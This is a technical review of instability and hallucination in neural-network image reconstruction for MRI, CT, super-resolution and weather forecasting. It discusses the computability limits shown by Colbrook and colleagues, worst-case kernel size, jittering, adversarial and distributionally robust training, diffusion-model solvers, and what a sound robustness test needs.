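Even when a stable and accurate network exists, it may be impossible to compute. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen prove this in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* for problems that classical solvers use, such as finding the image with the smallest ‖x‖₁ that fits the measurements to within a given error. For the families of problems they consider, a network exists that maps the measurements to a solution. But a computer can only work with rounded values of A and y, even if it can get them to any chosen number of digits.

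Minimising |x₁| + |x₂| subject to x₁ + a·x₂ = 1 illustrates the difficulty. The solution is (1, 0) if a is slightly below 1, and (0, 1/a), which is close to (0, 1), if a is slightly above 1. Suppose a is exactly 1. The computer receives 1.000… and must at some point stop reading digits and give an answer. It would give the same answer for values of a slightly below and slightly above 1 that round to the same digits. The correct solutions for those values are about √2 apart, so the answer is wrong by about 0.7 or more for at least one of them.

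Colbrook and colleagues' theorem is stronger than this example because it also covers problems that are well-conditioned by the standard measures. They construct classes of problems for which no training algorithm, even a randomised one, can reliably reach a certain number of correct digits. A lower accuracy is possible but may require an arbitrarily large amount of training data. A still lower accuracy is possible with a limited amount.

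They illustrated the limit with three classes of problems and two types of network. For both types, the errors stayed between 0.26 and 0.30 in the hardest class. They were about 0.003 in the next class and at most 0.000003 in the easiest. An error as small as the last would not matter to a radiologist, so the theorem's practical importance depends on which class a real scan resembles. The theorem does not imply that MRI belongs to the hardest class. The limit also applies to classical solvers, because the networks are used to solve the same minimisation problems.

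Colbrook and colleagues next looked for conditions under which an algorithm can find a stable and accurate network. Their main condition resembles restricted isometry and keeps sparse images away from the null space. It treats coarse and fine wavelets separately, because natural images usually have a larger share of non-zero coefficients at coarse scales. For Fourier measurements and the simplest wavelets, they describe a random sampling pattern that meets the condition with high probability.

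When the condition holds, their algorithm constructs a Fast Iterative REstarted NETwork, or FIRENET. This is an unrolled network that repeatedly restarts its iterative method with new settings, which makes it converge much faster. The proven error bound has one part that is proportional to the noise, one that depends on how far the image is from sparse, and one that shrinks exponentially as the number of layers grows.

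The algorithm computes a FIRENET from the forward operator and the sparsity settings, without using example images. In this report's terms, a FIRENET is therefore a classical solver in the form of a neural network. Its stability shows that the neural-network format does not itself cause instability, but it does not show that training on images produces stable networks.

Colbrook and colleagues attacked AUTOMAP and a FIRENET separately, using the same image and sampling pattern, and found that AUTOMAP was unstable while the FIRENET remained stable. They also used a FIRENET to stabilise the output of an unstable network. The FIRENET's stability guarantee covers all noise, whereas the evidence that an ordinary network is stable is only that one attack failed. However, the guarantee is useful only for images that are close to sparse, and a FIRENET may be less accurate than a good trained network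 on images with other regularities.

In another experiment, they trained a U-Net on images of ellipses. The network was quite stable, but when they added a detail unlike anything in the training set, the reconstruction washed it out almost completely. This is the same trade-off between stability and detail as in the tumour example.

They also argue that adversarial training can't resolve the conflict when two different images produce the same data. Suppose training includes both images and penalises the worst squared error over small perturbations. The network receives the same input for both, so the best it can do is return their average. If one image contains a tumour and the other does not, the network returns a tumour at half strength, which is wrong for both patients.

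### How large can a false detail be?

Gottschling and colleagues' theorems describe conditions that lead to false details, but a hospital would also want to know how large such details can be. Iagaru and colleagues approach this by asking which realistic images could have produced the same measurements. They assume a set M of realistic images and noise with a norm below ε. The feasible set for measurements y then contains every image x in M with

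‖Ax − y‖ < ε.

The diameter of this set is the largest distance between any two images in it. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter over all measurements that may occur.

In the two-pixel example, suppose again that we measure only the sum and that M contains only (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Both images fit a sum of 1, so the kernel size is 0.85. If we replace the second image with (0.8, 0.5), the sums are 1 and 1.3. With noise below 0.1, each measurement then fits at most one image and the kernel size is zero. The forward operator and its null space are the same in both cases, but the kernel size changes because it depends on whether the null space contains, or nearly contains, differences between images that actually occur.

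The diameter of the feasible set gives a lower limit on a solver's worst-case error and, for some solvers, an upper limit too. Suppose x and x′ are two images in the feasible set that are a full diameter apart. Whatever image z a solver returns, its distances to x and x′ add up to at least the diameter, so the error is at least half the diameter for one of them. If the solver's output is realistic, meaning that it belongs to M, and agrees with the data to within the noise, then it lies in the feasible set along with the true image, and the error is at most the diameter. Iagaru and colleagues therefore prove that such a solver can't add a false detail larger than the worst-case kernel size.

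The upper limit doesn't cover an ordinary U-Net, because nothing forces its output to agree with the measurements. It could add a detail larger than the missing data would allow. Forcing the output to be realistic can also increase the worst-case error. In the example with a kernel size of 0.85, returning the average (0.5, 0.5) limits the error to 0.42, but that isn't a realistic image. A solver that must return a realistic image has to choose one of the two and risks an error of 0.85. Iagaru and colleagues mention a related result from information theory, that pursuing a more natural-looking image increases the risk of hallucinations.

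Many generative models can produce several images from the same measurements. Iagaru and colleagues therefore treat the output as a set of images and judge it by the one furthest from the truth. If nine samples are accurate and one contains a false lesion, that one determines the error. This standard is strict, but a radiologist who sees only the inaccurate one could make the wrong diagnosis.

They then give exact conditions for detail transfer by solvers whose outputs are realistic and agree with the data. The solver must sometimes return the image with the detail, x + d, when that is the true image. For every noise vector in a suitable set, its error on x + d must also be too small. Gottschling and colleagues had shown that high accuracy on such an image is enough to cause a hallucination, and by the new theorem, detail transfer cannot happen without that accuracy. The theorem also covers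 non-linear forward operators.

In the two-pixel example, a solver that always returns (0.8, 0.2) is perfectly accurate when that is the true image, but its output is a hallucination when the true image is (0.2, 0.8). A generative model that returned both images would have an error of 0.85 in either case, because the strict standard counts the wrong sample. It would not meet the small-error condition, but a user could see from the two samples that the measurements do not determine the image.

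Too much stability also leads to false details. A solver that always returns the same image of a healthy knee has an amplification of zero, but it shows that knee's anatomy for every patient. Iagaru and colleagues prove more generally that any solver that reacts too little to noise-sized changes in the data will add some small false details. If two realistic images produce similar data, such a solver returns almost the same image for both and must get some of their differences wrong. A solver that agrees with the data also adds false details if its samples are too similar to each other. These details are small relative to the diameter of the feasible set, so they may still matter to a doctor if the measurements are consistent with very different images.

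Applying the theory requires estimating the diameters. Iagaru and colleagues developed algorithms that estimate them from a sample of realistic images, and proved that the estimates converge to the true values under suitable assumptions about the sample. The algorithms require the forward operator but not the true image behind a given scan. An earlier method split the reconstruction error into a part that the scanner could measure and a part in the null space. Computing that split requires the true image, so the method is of little use for a new patient.

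They tested their approach on accelerated MRI and on sharpening satellite images and low-resolution handwritten digits, and report that it also works for modern generative models. Testing several tasks matters because the theory depends on the measurements and the set of realistic images rather than on a particular network design. The distance can also be a seminorm, which may ignore some pixels, so a user could compare images only within a ligament and avoid missing a local difference that would be obscured by including the rest of the knee.

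However, a low estimate does not guarantee that a scan is safe. A collection of a few thousand knee scans may contain no two whose data agree to within the noise. The diameter calculated directly from that collection would then be zero, even if a patient with a rare tear could produce the same data as a healthy one. The estimate can only reveal ambiguities between images in the sample, and rare injuries are the most likely to be missing from it.

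## Does training with noise make reconstruction networks stable?

Training with noise usually makes reconstruction networks more stable, but it doesn't guarantee stability, and too much noise blurs the images. The usual method is jittering, which adds fresh random noise to the measurements each time the network trains on them. In tests on image denoising, jittering matched adversarial training in protecting a network against worst-case noise, with about a quarter of the computation. Jittering also helped in MRI and deblurring, but adversarial training worked better.

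### The inverse crime

An inverse crime is the mistake of developing a solver on simulated measurements without noise. The solver may then recover every image perfectly with a rule that fails on real data. In the earlier two-pixel problem with measurements x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 1.01x₂, the exact formula makes no errors on noise-free data, so these results don't show that it can amplify noise 141 times. Genzel and colleagues suspect that networks trained on noise-free data also learn accurate but unstable rules.

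The problem can also arise with real scans. Researchers often take a complete scan, compute the target image from it, and then delete part of k-space to imitate a faster scan. The scanner's noise is then in both the target and the remaining measurements. If noise raises a recorded value from 0.50 to 0.52, the target also contains 0.52, so training does not penalize a network for passing the error on unchanged.

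This qualifies a conclusion that Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023) draw in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*. They argue that training on real data improves robustness somewhat, because such data often contain slight noise. This noise can only help if it is absent from the target image.

Genzel and colleagues drew new noise for every pass through the training data and varied its strength at random between zero and a maximum, so that one network could handle different noise levels. To isolate the effect of jittering, they trained ItNet on the handwritten digits with and without it. Without jittering, the error rose sharply at about 15% worst-case noise. This is a large perturbation, since TV minimisation already had an error of about 51% at 10% noise. The result therefore shows that jittering prevents this sharp rise at high noise levels, but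 it doesn't show how much jittering helps against faint perturbations.

Their CT experiment is more informative about faint perturbations. A U-Net trained without noise strengthened distortions that were almost imperceptible in the filtered back projection, while a U-Net trained with jittering was clearly more robust. Both experiments compared otherwise similar networks, so they are good evidence that the noise made the difference. Gottschling and colleagues trained three versions of ItNet with different amounts of noise, and their results also support this conclusion.

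Training with noise is not always enough, since AUTOMAP was trained with noise and was still unstable. The noise in its training data may have been too weak. The design may also matter, because AUTOMAP has to learn the whole mapping from k-space to image. Some of Genzel and colleagues' networks also learned this step, but in the experiments with random measurements they started from a stable classical formula. Retraining AUTOMAP with several noise levels would help separate these explanations.

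### Why noise helps solvers more than classifiers

Jittering works by penalising amplification. If w is random noise with standard deviation σ in each measurement, then for small σ

E‖Rec(y + w) − x‖₂² ≈ ‖Rec(y) − x‖₂² + σ²‖J‖²,

where J is the Jacobian of the solver and ‖J‖² is the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. The first term is the ordinary error. The second is large if the solver reacts strongly to noise, so training has to balance accuracy against stability.

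The same formula explains why jittering does less for classifiers. If a classifier's score has gradient g, worst-case noise with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, the usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10, changes the score by about 0.5‖g‖₂. Random noise with standard deviation σ typically changes it by σ‖g‖₂, so σ would have to be 0.5 to match. Noise that strong, with a standard deviation of half the range from black to white in each of the 3,072 colour values and a total norm of about 28, would hide most of the picture.

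A solver avoids this problem if its singular values are similar, because a moderate amount of random noise then covers the harmful directions too.

Another option is to add the penalty σ²‖J‖² directly to the training loss. When Krainovic and colleagues did this for denoising, the networks were about as robust as with jittering and produced less blurred images. However, their error without an attack was slightly higher, and each pass through the data took four times as long. Penalising large network weights, a common way to prevent overfitting, was less effective.

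### A denoiser with a single number

The simplest inverse problem is denoising, where A leaves the image unchanged and the measurements are y = x + z, with random noise z. Take the solver f(y) = ay, which has just one number to learn. Its error is

ay − x = (a − 1)x + az.

Let s be the norm of the image and ν the norm of the noise. In high dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to the image, so the norm of the error is close to √((1 − a)²s² + a²ν²). An attacker adds a perturbation e with a norm of at most η, which the solver multiplies by a. The attack does most damage if it points in the same direction as the existing error, and the total is then

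aη + √((1 − a)²s² + a²ν²).

Without an attack, the best choice is a = s²/(s² + ν²). For s = 1 and ν = 0.5, this gives a = 0.8. The solver darkens the image slightly because doing so removes more noise than signal. Jittering with noise of norm ω simply adds to the noise already there:

a = s²/(s² + ν² + ω²).

Worst-case training minimises the total error under attack. Setting its derivative to zero gives

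a = (s² − ηsν/√(s² + ν² − η²)) / (s² + ν²)

for η below s. With η = 0.3, a falls to 0.69. Jittering with ω = 0.45 leads to exactly the same value, so here the jittering noise has to be 1.5 times as large as the attack.

| Training | a | Error without noise | Error with random noise | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-free data | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Data with the actual noise | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
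| Jittering or worst-case training | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on the noise actually present. Also training against the attack lowers the worst-case error only from 0.69 to 0.67, and raises the error with ordinary noise from 0.45 to 0.46.

Without random noise, the error under attack is aη + (1 − a)s. When the attack η is weaker than the signal s, this error is smallest at a = 1, so even worst-case training would leave the image unchanged. Plain denoising is already stable, because returning the data unchanged has an amplification of only 1.

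Krainovic and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. They considered signals that lie in a known d-dimensional subspace and allowed every linear solver, not just multiplication by one number. As d grows, the solver with the smallest worst-case error projects the data onto the subspace and multiplies the result by the value of a given above, where ν includes only the noise within the subspace. They also gave a formula for the jittering level that produces the same solver. The hard part of the proof is showing that no other linear solver does better.

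### When the scanner records some patterns weakly

Jittering is generally no longer optimal once the forward operator records some patterns more strongly than others. Suppose three independent patterns each have variance 1, and the scanner records them at strengths of 1, 0.2 and 0.1. An exact inverse multiplies the recorded values by 1, 5 and 10. Jittering changes each multiplier from 1/λ to

λ/(λ² + c),

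where λ is the recorded strength and c is the variance of the noise, including the jittering. With c = 0.005, the multipliers become 0.995, 4.4 and 6.7. The largest amplification is now a third smaller, but the second pattern also loses about 11% of its strength.

Worst-case training leaves the second pattern alone. Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, proved that for a linear solver it caps the largest multipliers at a common value and keeps all the others exact. For a perturbation of norm 0.1 and equal weight on clean and attacked data, the multipliers in the example are 1, 5 and 6.7. An attack can only exploit the largest multiplier, so reducing the second would cost accuracy without reducing the worst case. (Their theorem assumes that the attacker uses the same perturbation for every image.)

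Without an attack, the cap raises the average squared error for the weakly recorded pattern from 0 to 0.11, because the solver reconstructs the pattern at only two-thirds of its strength. Under attack, the cap lowers the squared error from 1 to 0.56. If the scanner recorded every pattern well, the cap would hardly change anything.

Krainovic and colleagues could not prove which linear solver is best for a general forward operator, but they derived a formula that agreed with their simulations. In one simulation, where the recorded strengths fell evenly from 1 towards 0, jittering gave a somewhat higher worst-case error than the formula's solver, but the difference was small compared with the improvement over ordinary training.

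### Jittering and adversarial training in U-Nets

Krainovic and colleagues then compared ordinary training, jittering and adversarial training in U-Nets, which are not linear. They used three tasks: removing noise from ImageNet photographs, sharpening blurred photographs (deconvolution), and reconstructing single-coil fastMRI knee scans from a quarter of the usual data. The MRI network had about 31,000 training images. Adversarial training minimised

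E [ max over ‖e‖₂ ≤ η of ‖Rec(y + e) − x‖₂² ],

with a few steps of projected gradient ascent to find e for each image.

The attacks were strong, reaching about 55% of the norm of the measurements for photographs and about 17% for MRI (30% and 3% of the squared norm). Genzel and colleagues used attacks of at most 2.5% of the norm for their knee scans.

In denoising, networks trained with jittering had about the same error under attack as adversarially trained networks, and a lower error on unattacked data. The best jittering levels were also close to those predicted by the theory, even though it assumes that images lie in a linear subspace and photographs do not. To make the prediction, Krainovic and colleagues treated the images as having 32,000 dimensions instead of the full 49,152.

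In MRI and deconvolution, the ordinary networks were more sensitive to attack than in denoising. Jittering made them considerably more robust, but adversarial training achieved a lower worst-case error in both tasks. This fits the linear theory, since blurring weakens fine patterns and an undersampled scan misses some altogether.

Jittering also tended to make images smoother than adversarial training did, most noticeably in deconvolution. Krainovic and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the total variation of the outputs. Smoothing may be harmless in a photograph, but in a knee scan it could hide the texture that distinguishes an intact ligament from a slightly torn one. The researchers compared errors on unattacked data only for denoising, so the loss of accuracy in MRI is unknown.

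Training the denoiser took 3.0 GPU hours with or without jittering and 12.2 hours with adversarial training, which used three attack steps per image. Memory use was almost the same. However, jittering needs a suitable noise level, which Krainovic and colleagues found by training a separate network for each of many levels. Training five such networks would take 15 hours, longer than one run of adversarial training. But the same five networks can serve for attacks of any size, whereas adversarial training needs a new run for each size.

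Jittering has not worked in every study. Krainovic and colleagues cite Gandikota and colleagues, who found in 2022 that a deblurring network called DeepWiener was still sensitive to ℓ∞ perturbations after training with a range of noise levels. An ℓ∞ budget allows different perturbations than an ℓ2 budget does, and a fixed range of noise levels may not include the best level.

### A second network that produces the attacks

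Raj and colleagues wanted to avoid running a full attack on every training image. They trained a second network, G, to look at the measurements and output a harmful perturbation in a single pass. The solver minimises

E [ ‖Rec(Ax) − x‖₂² + λ‖Rec(Ax + G(Ax)) − x‖₂² ],

while G tries to increase the second term without exceeding a size limit. The first term preserves accuracy on clean data. Training begins with this term alone, because attacks on a network that cannot yet reconstruct anything are meaningless. After that, the two networks learn together.

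They tested the method on handwritten digits with 100 measurements for 784 pixels, and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with 1,000 measurements for 12,288 pixel values. They compared it with ordinary training, a penalty on large weights, and Parseval networks, which limit each layer's amplification to about 1. The network trained against G had the lowest worst-case error at every attack strength they tried.

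With random Gaussian measurements, adversarial training also gave higher accuracy on clean data than the alternatives. With measurements based on the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, all the methods were about equally accurate on clean data. So this experiment shows no loss of accuracy from adversarial training.

But the result for Gaussian measurements is weaker evidence of stability than it first appears. The new network's advantage stayed roughly constant as the attack grew, so the attack added about as much error to this network as to the others. Adversarial training seems to have made the network more accurate there without making it less sensitive. With the cosine measurements, the advantage was negligible without an attack and grew with the attack's strength, as expected if the network had become more stable. The largest singular value of those measurements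 was eight to nine times the smallest, compared with about twice for the Gaussian ones, so there was more amplification for training to remove.

Raj and colleagues also retrained the CT network of Jin and colleagues with 884 clinical images and 143 views. After an attack, the ordinary network's reconstructions showed streaks and other artefacts that were mostly absent from the retrained network's.

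Raj and colleagues did not include a network trained with jittering in their comparison. They trained the ordinary networks on noise-free measurements, which is the inverse crime, so adding random noise during training might have produced much of the same improvement. The saving in computation is also uncertain, because G replaces several attack steps per image but must itself be trained, and they report no training times.

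### Averaging over noisy copies

Another way to use noise is randomised smoothing. For a solver, the natural equivalent of the classifier's majority vote is an average:

Rec_smooth(y) = E[Rec(y + w)].

Krainovic and colleagues point out that this has no effect on a linear solver, because the noise averages out and leaves the original output. It can only help where the solver is non-linear.

In an unrolled network, the step towards the measurements is linear apart from a constant, so averaging it over noise does nothing. A smoothed unrolled network can therefore restrict the averaging to the learned part:

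xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − αₜAᵀ(Axₜ − y) + E[CNNₜ(xₜ + w)].

This smoothing does not address the cause if the instability comes mainly from the data steps, as Zhang and colleagues found for one multi-coil MRI network. It may help if the instability comes from the learned corrections, but it can also blur details that the corrections would otherwise restore. With eight steps and ten noisy copies, each reconstruction needs 80 network evaluations instead of eight.

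Smoothing also gives a much less useful guarantee for reconstruction than for classification. Suppose every output pixel lies between 0 and 1 and we smooth the whole solver with noise of standard deviation σ. A perturbation of norm r can then change any pixel by at most 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1, which is 0.38 when σ = r. But for an image of 65,536 pixels with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.3, a 1% perturbation has a norm of about 0.77. Smoothing 10,941 measurements with σ = 0.77 would add noise with a norm of about 80, slightly more than the image's norm. Krainovic and colleagues discuss smoothing but do not test it, so their experiments don't show how much it would reduce the worst-case error in practice.

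### Training for the worst distribution

Adversarial training sets the same limit on the perturbation of every image. Distributionally robust training instead limits the average perturbation over the whole dataset, so an attacker can change some measurements a lot and others hardly at all. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues, June 2026) adapted this approach to solvers. Its main version keeps the true images fixed and lets only the measurements change, as they would with noise or an error in the forward operator.

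If the average squared size of the changes is at most η², they prove that the root-mean-square error is at most

F + Lη,

where F is the error on the training data and L is the solver's Lipschitz constant, here the largest amplification anywhere. A solver with F = 0.10 and L = 10 has a limit of 0.30 for η = 0.02. Another with F = 0.15 and L = 2 has a limit of 0.19, so it has the better guarantee despite being less accurate on the training data.

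In practice they don't minimise this bound. For each image, they draw several noisy copies of the measurements, compute the error ℓ for each copy, and minimise approximately

τ · log( average of exp(ℓ/τ) ).

This puts more weight on the copies with larger errors. For two copies with errors of 1 and 3 and τ = 1, the result is about 2.4, between the average of 2 and the maximum of 3. A very large τ gives the plain average, which is the same as jittering, and a very small one gives the maximum. But even the maximum is taken over only a few random copies (five for the digits and four for CT), which are unlikely to include a rare harmful direction.

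Van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues compared a U-Net trained this way with one trained in the standard way on noisy data. On blurred handwritten digits, the robust network had a lower error at high noise levels. It also performed better with a different type of noise and with types of blur absent from its training. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, the two networks had similar errors at low noise, but the standard one began to add false details as the noise grew. The noise in the robust network's training copies had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the standard network, so greater training noise does not explain the robust network's advantage.

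The gain came with some loss of accuracy when the allowed changes were very large. In a test with a simpler network, a small limit on the changes gave better images at low noise, while a large limit gave better but smoother images at high noise.

The method also takes more computation than jittering. Each training step processes several copies of every image, and the search for the right weighting trains a new network for each candidate value. For the digits, the search range and tolerance imply that the range is halved about eight times.

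These experiments used random noise and altered blur rather than attacks, so they don't show how far the worst-case error fell. The standard networks were also trained at a single noise level and then tested at much higher ones. In CT, for example, the training data simulated 1,000 photons per measurement, and the tests went down to 30. Networks trained with jittering over a range of noise levels, as Genzel and colleagues did, would have been a stronger baseline.

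### What a sound robustness test needs

A test of a training method has to separate its effect from that of ordinary noise. Genzel and colleagues did this by training networks with and without jittering. A method that needs more computation should be compared with a network trained with a well-chosen level of jittering, as in the experiments by Krainovic and colleagues. Without that comparison, an apparent benefit of adversarial training may just come from correcting the inverse crime.

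The attack should change the measurements directly. Antun and colleagues perturbed the image and then applied the forward operator. Raj and colleagues point out that this can hide an instability. Suppose the scanner multiplies a certain pattern in the image by 0.01 and the solver multiplies it by 100 to recover it. If the pattern changes by 0.01 in the image, it changes by 0.0001 in the data and by 0.01 in the reconstruction, so the solver looks stable. But a change of 0.01 made directly in the data becomes a change of 1 in the reconstruction.

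The test attack should also be stronger than the one used in training, because a network may learn to resist the attacks found by one particular search without becoming stable. Krainovic and colleagues used the same type of gradient search for both, always starting from a perturbation of zero. Starting from several random perturbations, as Genzel and colleagues did, makes it less likely that the search stops early at a weak attack. The range of attack strengths also matters, because a test on the digits that stopped at 10% noise would not have reached the level at which ItNet's error rose sharply.

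Neither amplification nor total error is enough on its own to judge stability. In the CT experiment by van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues, the standard network amplified small random changes less than the robust one but produced worse images. The researchers suspect that the standard network returned a similar blurred image whatever the input. Total error can make a more accurate network look more stable, as the tests with Gaussian measurements by Raj and colleagues show.

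If the training method smooths the output, the test should also target small details, as Morshuis et al. did with knee injuries. Krainovic et al. and Raj et al. used only attacks designed to increase the error over the whole image, so it remains unclear whether their training methods protect the details a diagnosis depends on.

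## Do the findings hold for diffusion models, image restoration and other regression tasks?

Small perturbations can also cause large errors in MRI reconstruction with diffusion models, in super-resolution and in weather forecasting. It is less clear whether conventional methods for these tasks are more stable, because most studies attacked only neural networks. The one conventional method attacked in the studies below, bicubic interpolation for enlarging photographs, was much more robust than the networks, but it isn't designed to restore missing detail.

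### Solvers built on diffusion models

A diffusion model can serve as a solver's prior, its description of which images are plausible. The network trains on images with varying amounts of added noise and learns to remove the noise, which amounts to estimating ∇ₓ log p(x), the direction in which an image x becomes more plausible fastest. The solver accounts for the measurements y through Bayes' theorem, which gives ∇ₓ log p(x|y) = ∇ₓ log p(x) + ∇ₓ log p(y|x). The network supplies ∇ₓ log p(x). The other term, ∇ₓ log p(y|x), depends on the forward operator and moves the image towards agreement with the measurements. The solver starts from pure noise and alternates between a step for the prior and a step for the measurements. In MRI, the measurement step can simply overwrite the recorded frequencies of the current image with the measured values, so that the network only fills in the frequencies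 that the scanner skipped.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction*, tested such a solver on brain scans. They used PGD to compute perturbations for two non-diffusion reconstruction networks, ResUnet++ (a relative of the U-Net) and i-RIM (an unrolled network), then applied these perturbations to the diffusion solver, which they did not attack directly. A perturbation computed for ResUnet++, with an ℓ2 norm 1% of the data's, distorted the grey matter in the diffusion solver's image. Larger perturbations left a grain that looked like Gaussian noise, which a radiologist might mistake for scanner noise. SSIM fell sharply for all three methods as the perturbations grew.

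The attack therefore transfers, and a direct attack would probably do more damage. But Han and colleagues present the damage only as curves and example images, so we can't calculate an amplification to compare with other solvers. They also did not test random noise of the same size. Nor did they attack a classical solver, so their suggestion that total variation might be more robust is untested.

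### How randomness complicates an attack

A diffusion solver draws a random sample from the plausible images, so two runs on the same data can give different results. Suppose we measure only the sum of two pixels, and the only possible images are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.22), which are equally common. Their sums are 1 and 1.02. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the first image has a probability of 50.5% when the measured sum is 1 and 49.5% when it is 1.02. A perturbation of 0.02 therefore has almost no effect on the probabilities, yet about half of all pairs of runs on the same data produce images that are 0.83 apart.

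An evaluation should therefore compare many samples with and without the perturbation. Han and colleagues do not describe repeated runs, so chance may explain part of the difference in their example images.

Auras and colleagues point out that the probabilities can vary continuously with the data even where the most probable image jumps. In the example, a solver that always returned the most probable image would switch images at a sum of 1.01. But sampling is stable only if the solver assumes enough noise. If it assumed a standard deviation of 0.001, the same perturbation would change the output from almost certainly the first image to almost certainly the second. Han and colleagues completely overwrote the recorded frequencies, which treats the measurements as exact, so the prior can do little to correct a perturbation.

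Randomness also makes the attack harder to compute, because a perturbation that works for one random starting point may fail for another. In addition, Han and colleagues' solver evaluates its network 2,000 times per image, and calculating a gradient through so many steps takes a great deal of computation.

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) presents an attack on GenCast, Google's diffusion-based weather model. GenCast uses 40 denoising steps to predict each new state of the atmosphere. The attack replaces them with two, at noise levels drawn at random from the upper and lower halves of the usual range, and draws new noise for each of its 50 search steps. With one noise level instead of two, the attack had 59% of its effect on wind, 72% on temperature and 34% on rainfall. A poor attack can therefore make a diffusion model look much more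 robust than it is, as happened with classifier defences that hid their gradients.

Learning to remove noise may not make diffusion models robust, because training adds the noise to the image or forecast they learn to generate, not to the data they receive. GenCast's training adds no noise to the two weather states from which it makes a forecast, and the MRI prior is trained without measurements. Neither model's training includes the kind of jittering that helps reconstruction networks.

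### Super-resolution

Super-resolution networks turn a small image into a larger, sharper one. In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019) attacked eight networks that enlarge photographs fourfold in each direction. The attack altered each small image in 50 gradient-sign steps, within an ℓ∞ limit, to change the enlarged image as much as possible. At a limit of 8/255, the small images looked unchanged, but most of the enlarged ones had patterns like fingerprints.

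The table gives the PSNR between the clean and attacked outputs at this budget, averaged over 100 photographs. Lower values mean more damage. The last column shows the range for perturbations computed for the other seven networks.

| Network | Parameters | PSNR under its own attack | PSNR under transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESRGAN | 16.7 million | 9.6 dB | 15.2–18.9 dB |
| RRDB | 16.7 million | 14.6 dB | 22.2–29.7 dB |
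| 4PP-EUSR | 6.3 million | 15.0 dB | 21.2–26.6 dB |
| RCAN | 15.6 million | 15.9 dB | 23.7–28.6 dB |
| EDSR | 43.1 million | 16.1 dB | 24.1–30.6 dB |
| EDSR-baseline | 1.5 million | 19.2 dB | 26.1–35.5 dB |
| CARN | 1.1 million | 19.4 dB | 26.8–35.6 dB |
| CARN-M | 0.3 million | 26.7 dB | 33.5–40.5 dB |

Smaller networks tended to be more robust, but size may not be the reason, since most of the networks also differ in design. Comparing ESRGAN with RRDB is more informative because they have the same architecture. ESRGAN's training also rewarded realistic texture, as judged by a second network, and the attack changed its output about 1.8 times as much as RRDB's. Choi and colleagues suggest that networks trained this way turn small perturbations into unwanted texture.

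On a set of five photographs, the attack changed EDSR's input by 0.9% of the range from black to white and its output by 14% (root-mean-square values that correspond to 41.37 and 17.05 dB). The ratio of output change to input change was therefore about 16. The same calculation for the MRI attack in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* gives ratios of 8 to 12 for four combinations of network and scan, and 61 for the U-Net on brain scans. For the U-Net that Genzel and colleagues trained with noise, the knee results at 2.5% noise imply a ratio between roughly 1 and 2. The ratio therefore varies more among MRI networks than between a typical MRI network and EDSR, although the attacks had different aims and limits on perturbation size.

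The ℓ2 amplification for EDSR is about 66, partly because the output has 16 times as many pixels as the input. Simply copying each pixel into a 4 × 4 block would give an amplification of 4, even though the error in each pixel would stay the same. Comparisons between tasks with different output sizes should therefore use the change per pixel.

The true worst case for EDSR may be even worse, because the attack changed its input by only about two brightness levels per pixel, although the budget allowed eight. Each search step moved a pixel by a fiftieth of the budget, so a pixel could reach the limit only if every step went in the same direction.

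Choi and colleagues also attacked bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of 16 neighbours. It was much more robust, as expected, because with a common choice of weights, a perturbation of at most ε per pixel can change an output pixel by at most about 1.6ε. But bicubic interpolation leaves images blurred, much as strongly smoothed Tikhonov regularisation was stable partly because it discarded detail. Attacking a classical solver that tries to recover sharp edges, such as TV minimisation, would have been a fairer comparison.

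Attacks on super-resolution models can also change specific content. With a budget of 16/255, Choi and colleagues made ESRGAN turn the number 87 on a scorecard into 89, and all 20 people who looked at the enlarged image read 89. Shrinking the attacked input by one pixel and enlarging it again raised EDSR's PSNR from 16.1 to 25.0 dB. The attack was not designed to get around this defence, so an adaptive attack might undo some of the gain.

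### Is the forward operator to blame?

The condition number of a forward operator is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. If each pixel of a small image is the average of a 4 × 4 block, super-resolution is well-conditioned for the information that remains, because the operator records every block average equally strongly. However, 15 of every 16 dimensions lie in the null space. If EDSR's attacked output had still agreed with its input, nearly all of the false texture would have been in the null space. Single-coil MRI is similar, because the scanner records some frequencies at full strength and skips the rest.

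Deblurring has a different difficulty, because blur weakens fine patterns but may not remove them completely. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of two pixels reduces stripes that repeat every four pixels to 0.7% of their original strength. Undoing the blur exactly would also amplify noise with the same pattern by a factor of about 139. Both classical solvers and networks have to accept this amplification or leave the stripes partly blurred.

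Krainovic and colleagues found that ordinary U-Nets were more sensitive to attack in deblurring and MRI than in denoising, where the forward operator has a condition number of 1. This is the most direct evidence of a link between the forward operator and vulnerability, although the tasks also differed in other ways, such as the use of knee scans for MRI.

A good denoiser can still amplify some changes, however. Suppose each pixel is either black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The denoiser with the smallest average squared error is

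f(y) = 1/(1 + exp(−(y − 0.5)/0.2²)).

At y = 0.5, where black and white are equally likely, the slope is 1/(4 × 0.04) = 6.25, so the denoiser amplifies a small change more than sixfold. It hardly responds to small changes near 0 and 1, where most noisy pixels lie, so an attacker needs a fairly large perturbation to exploit the steep part.

Auras and colleagues cite an experiment in which limiting a denoising network's amplification to 1 drastically reduced its performance. This is a problem for plug-and-play methods, which use a trained denoiser as the prior in a classical iterative algorithm. Guarantees that the algorithm converges usually require this limit, so users may have to choose between the guarantee and a better denoiser.

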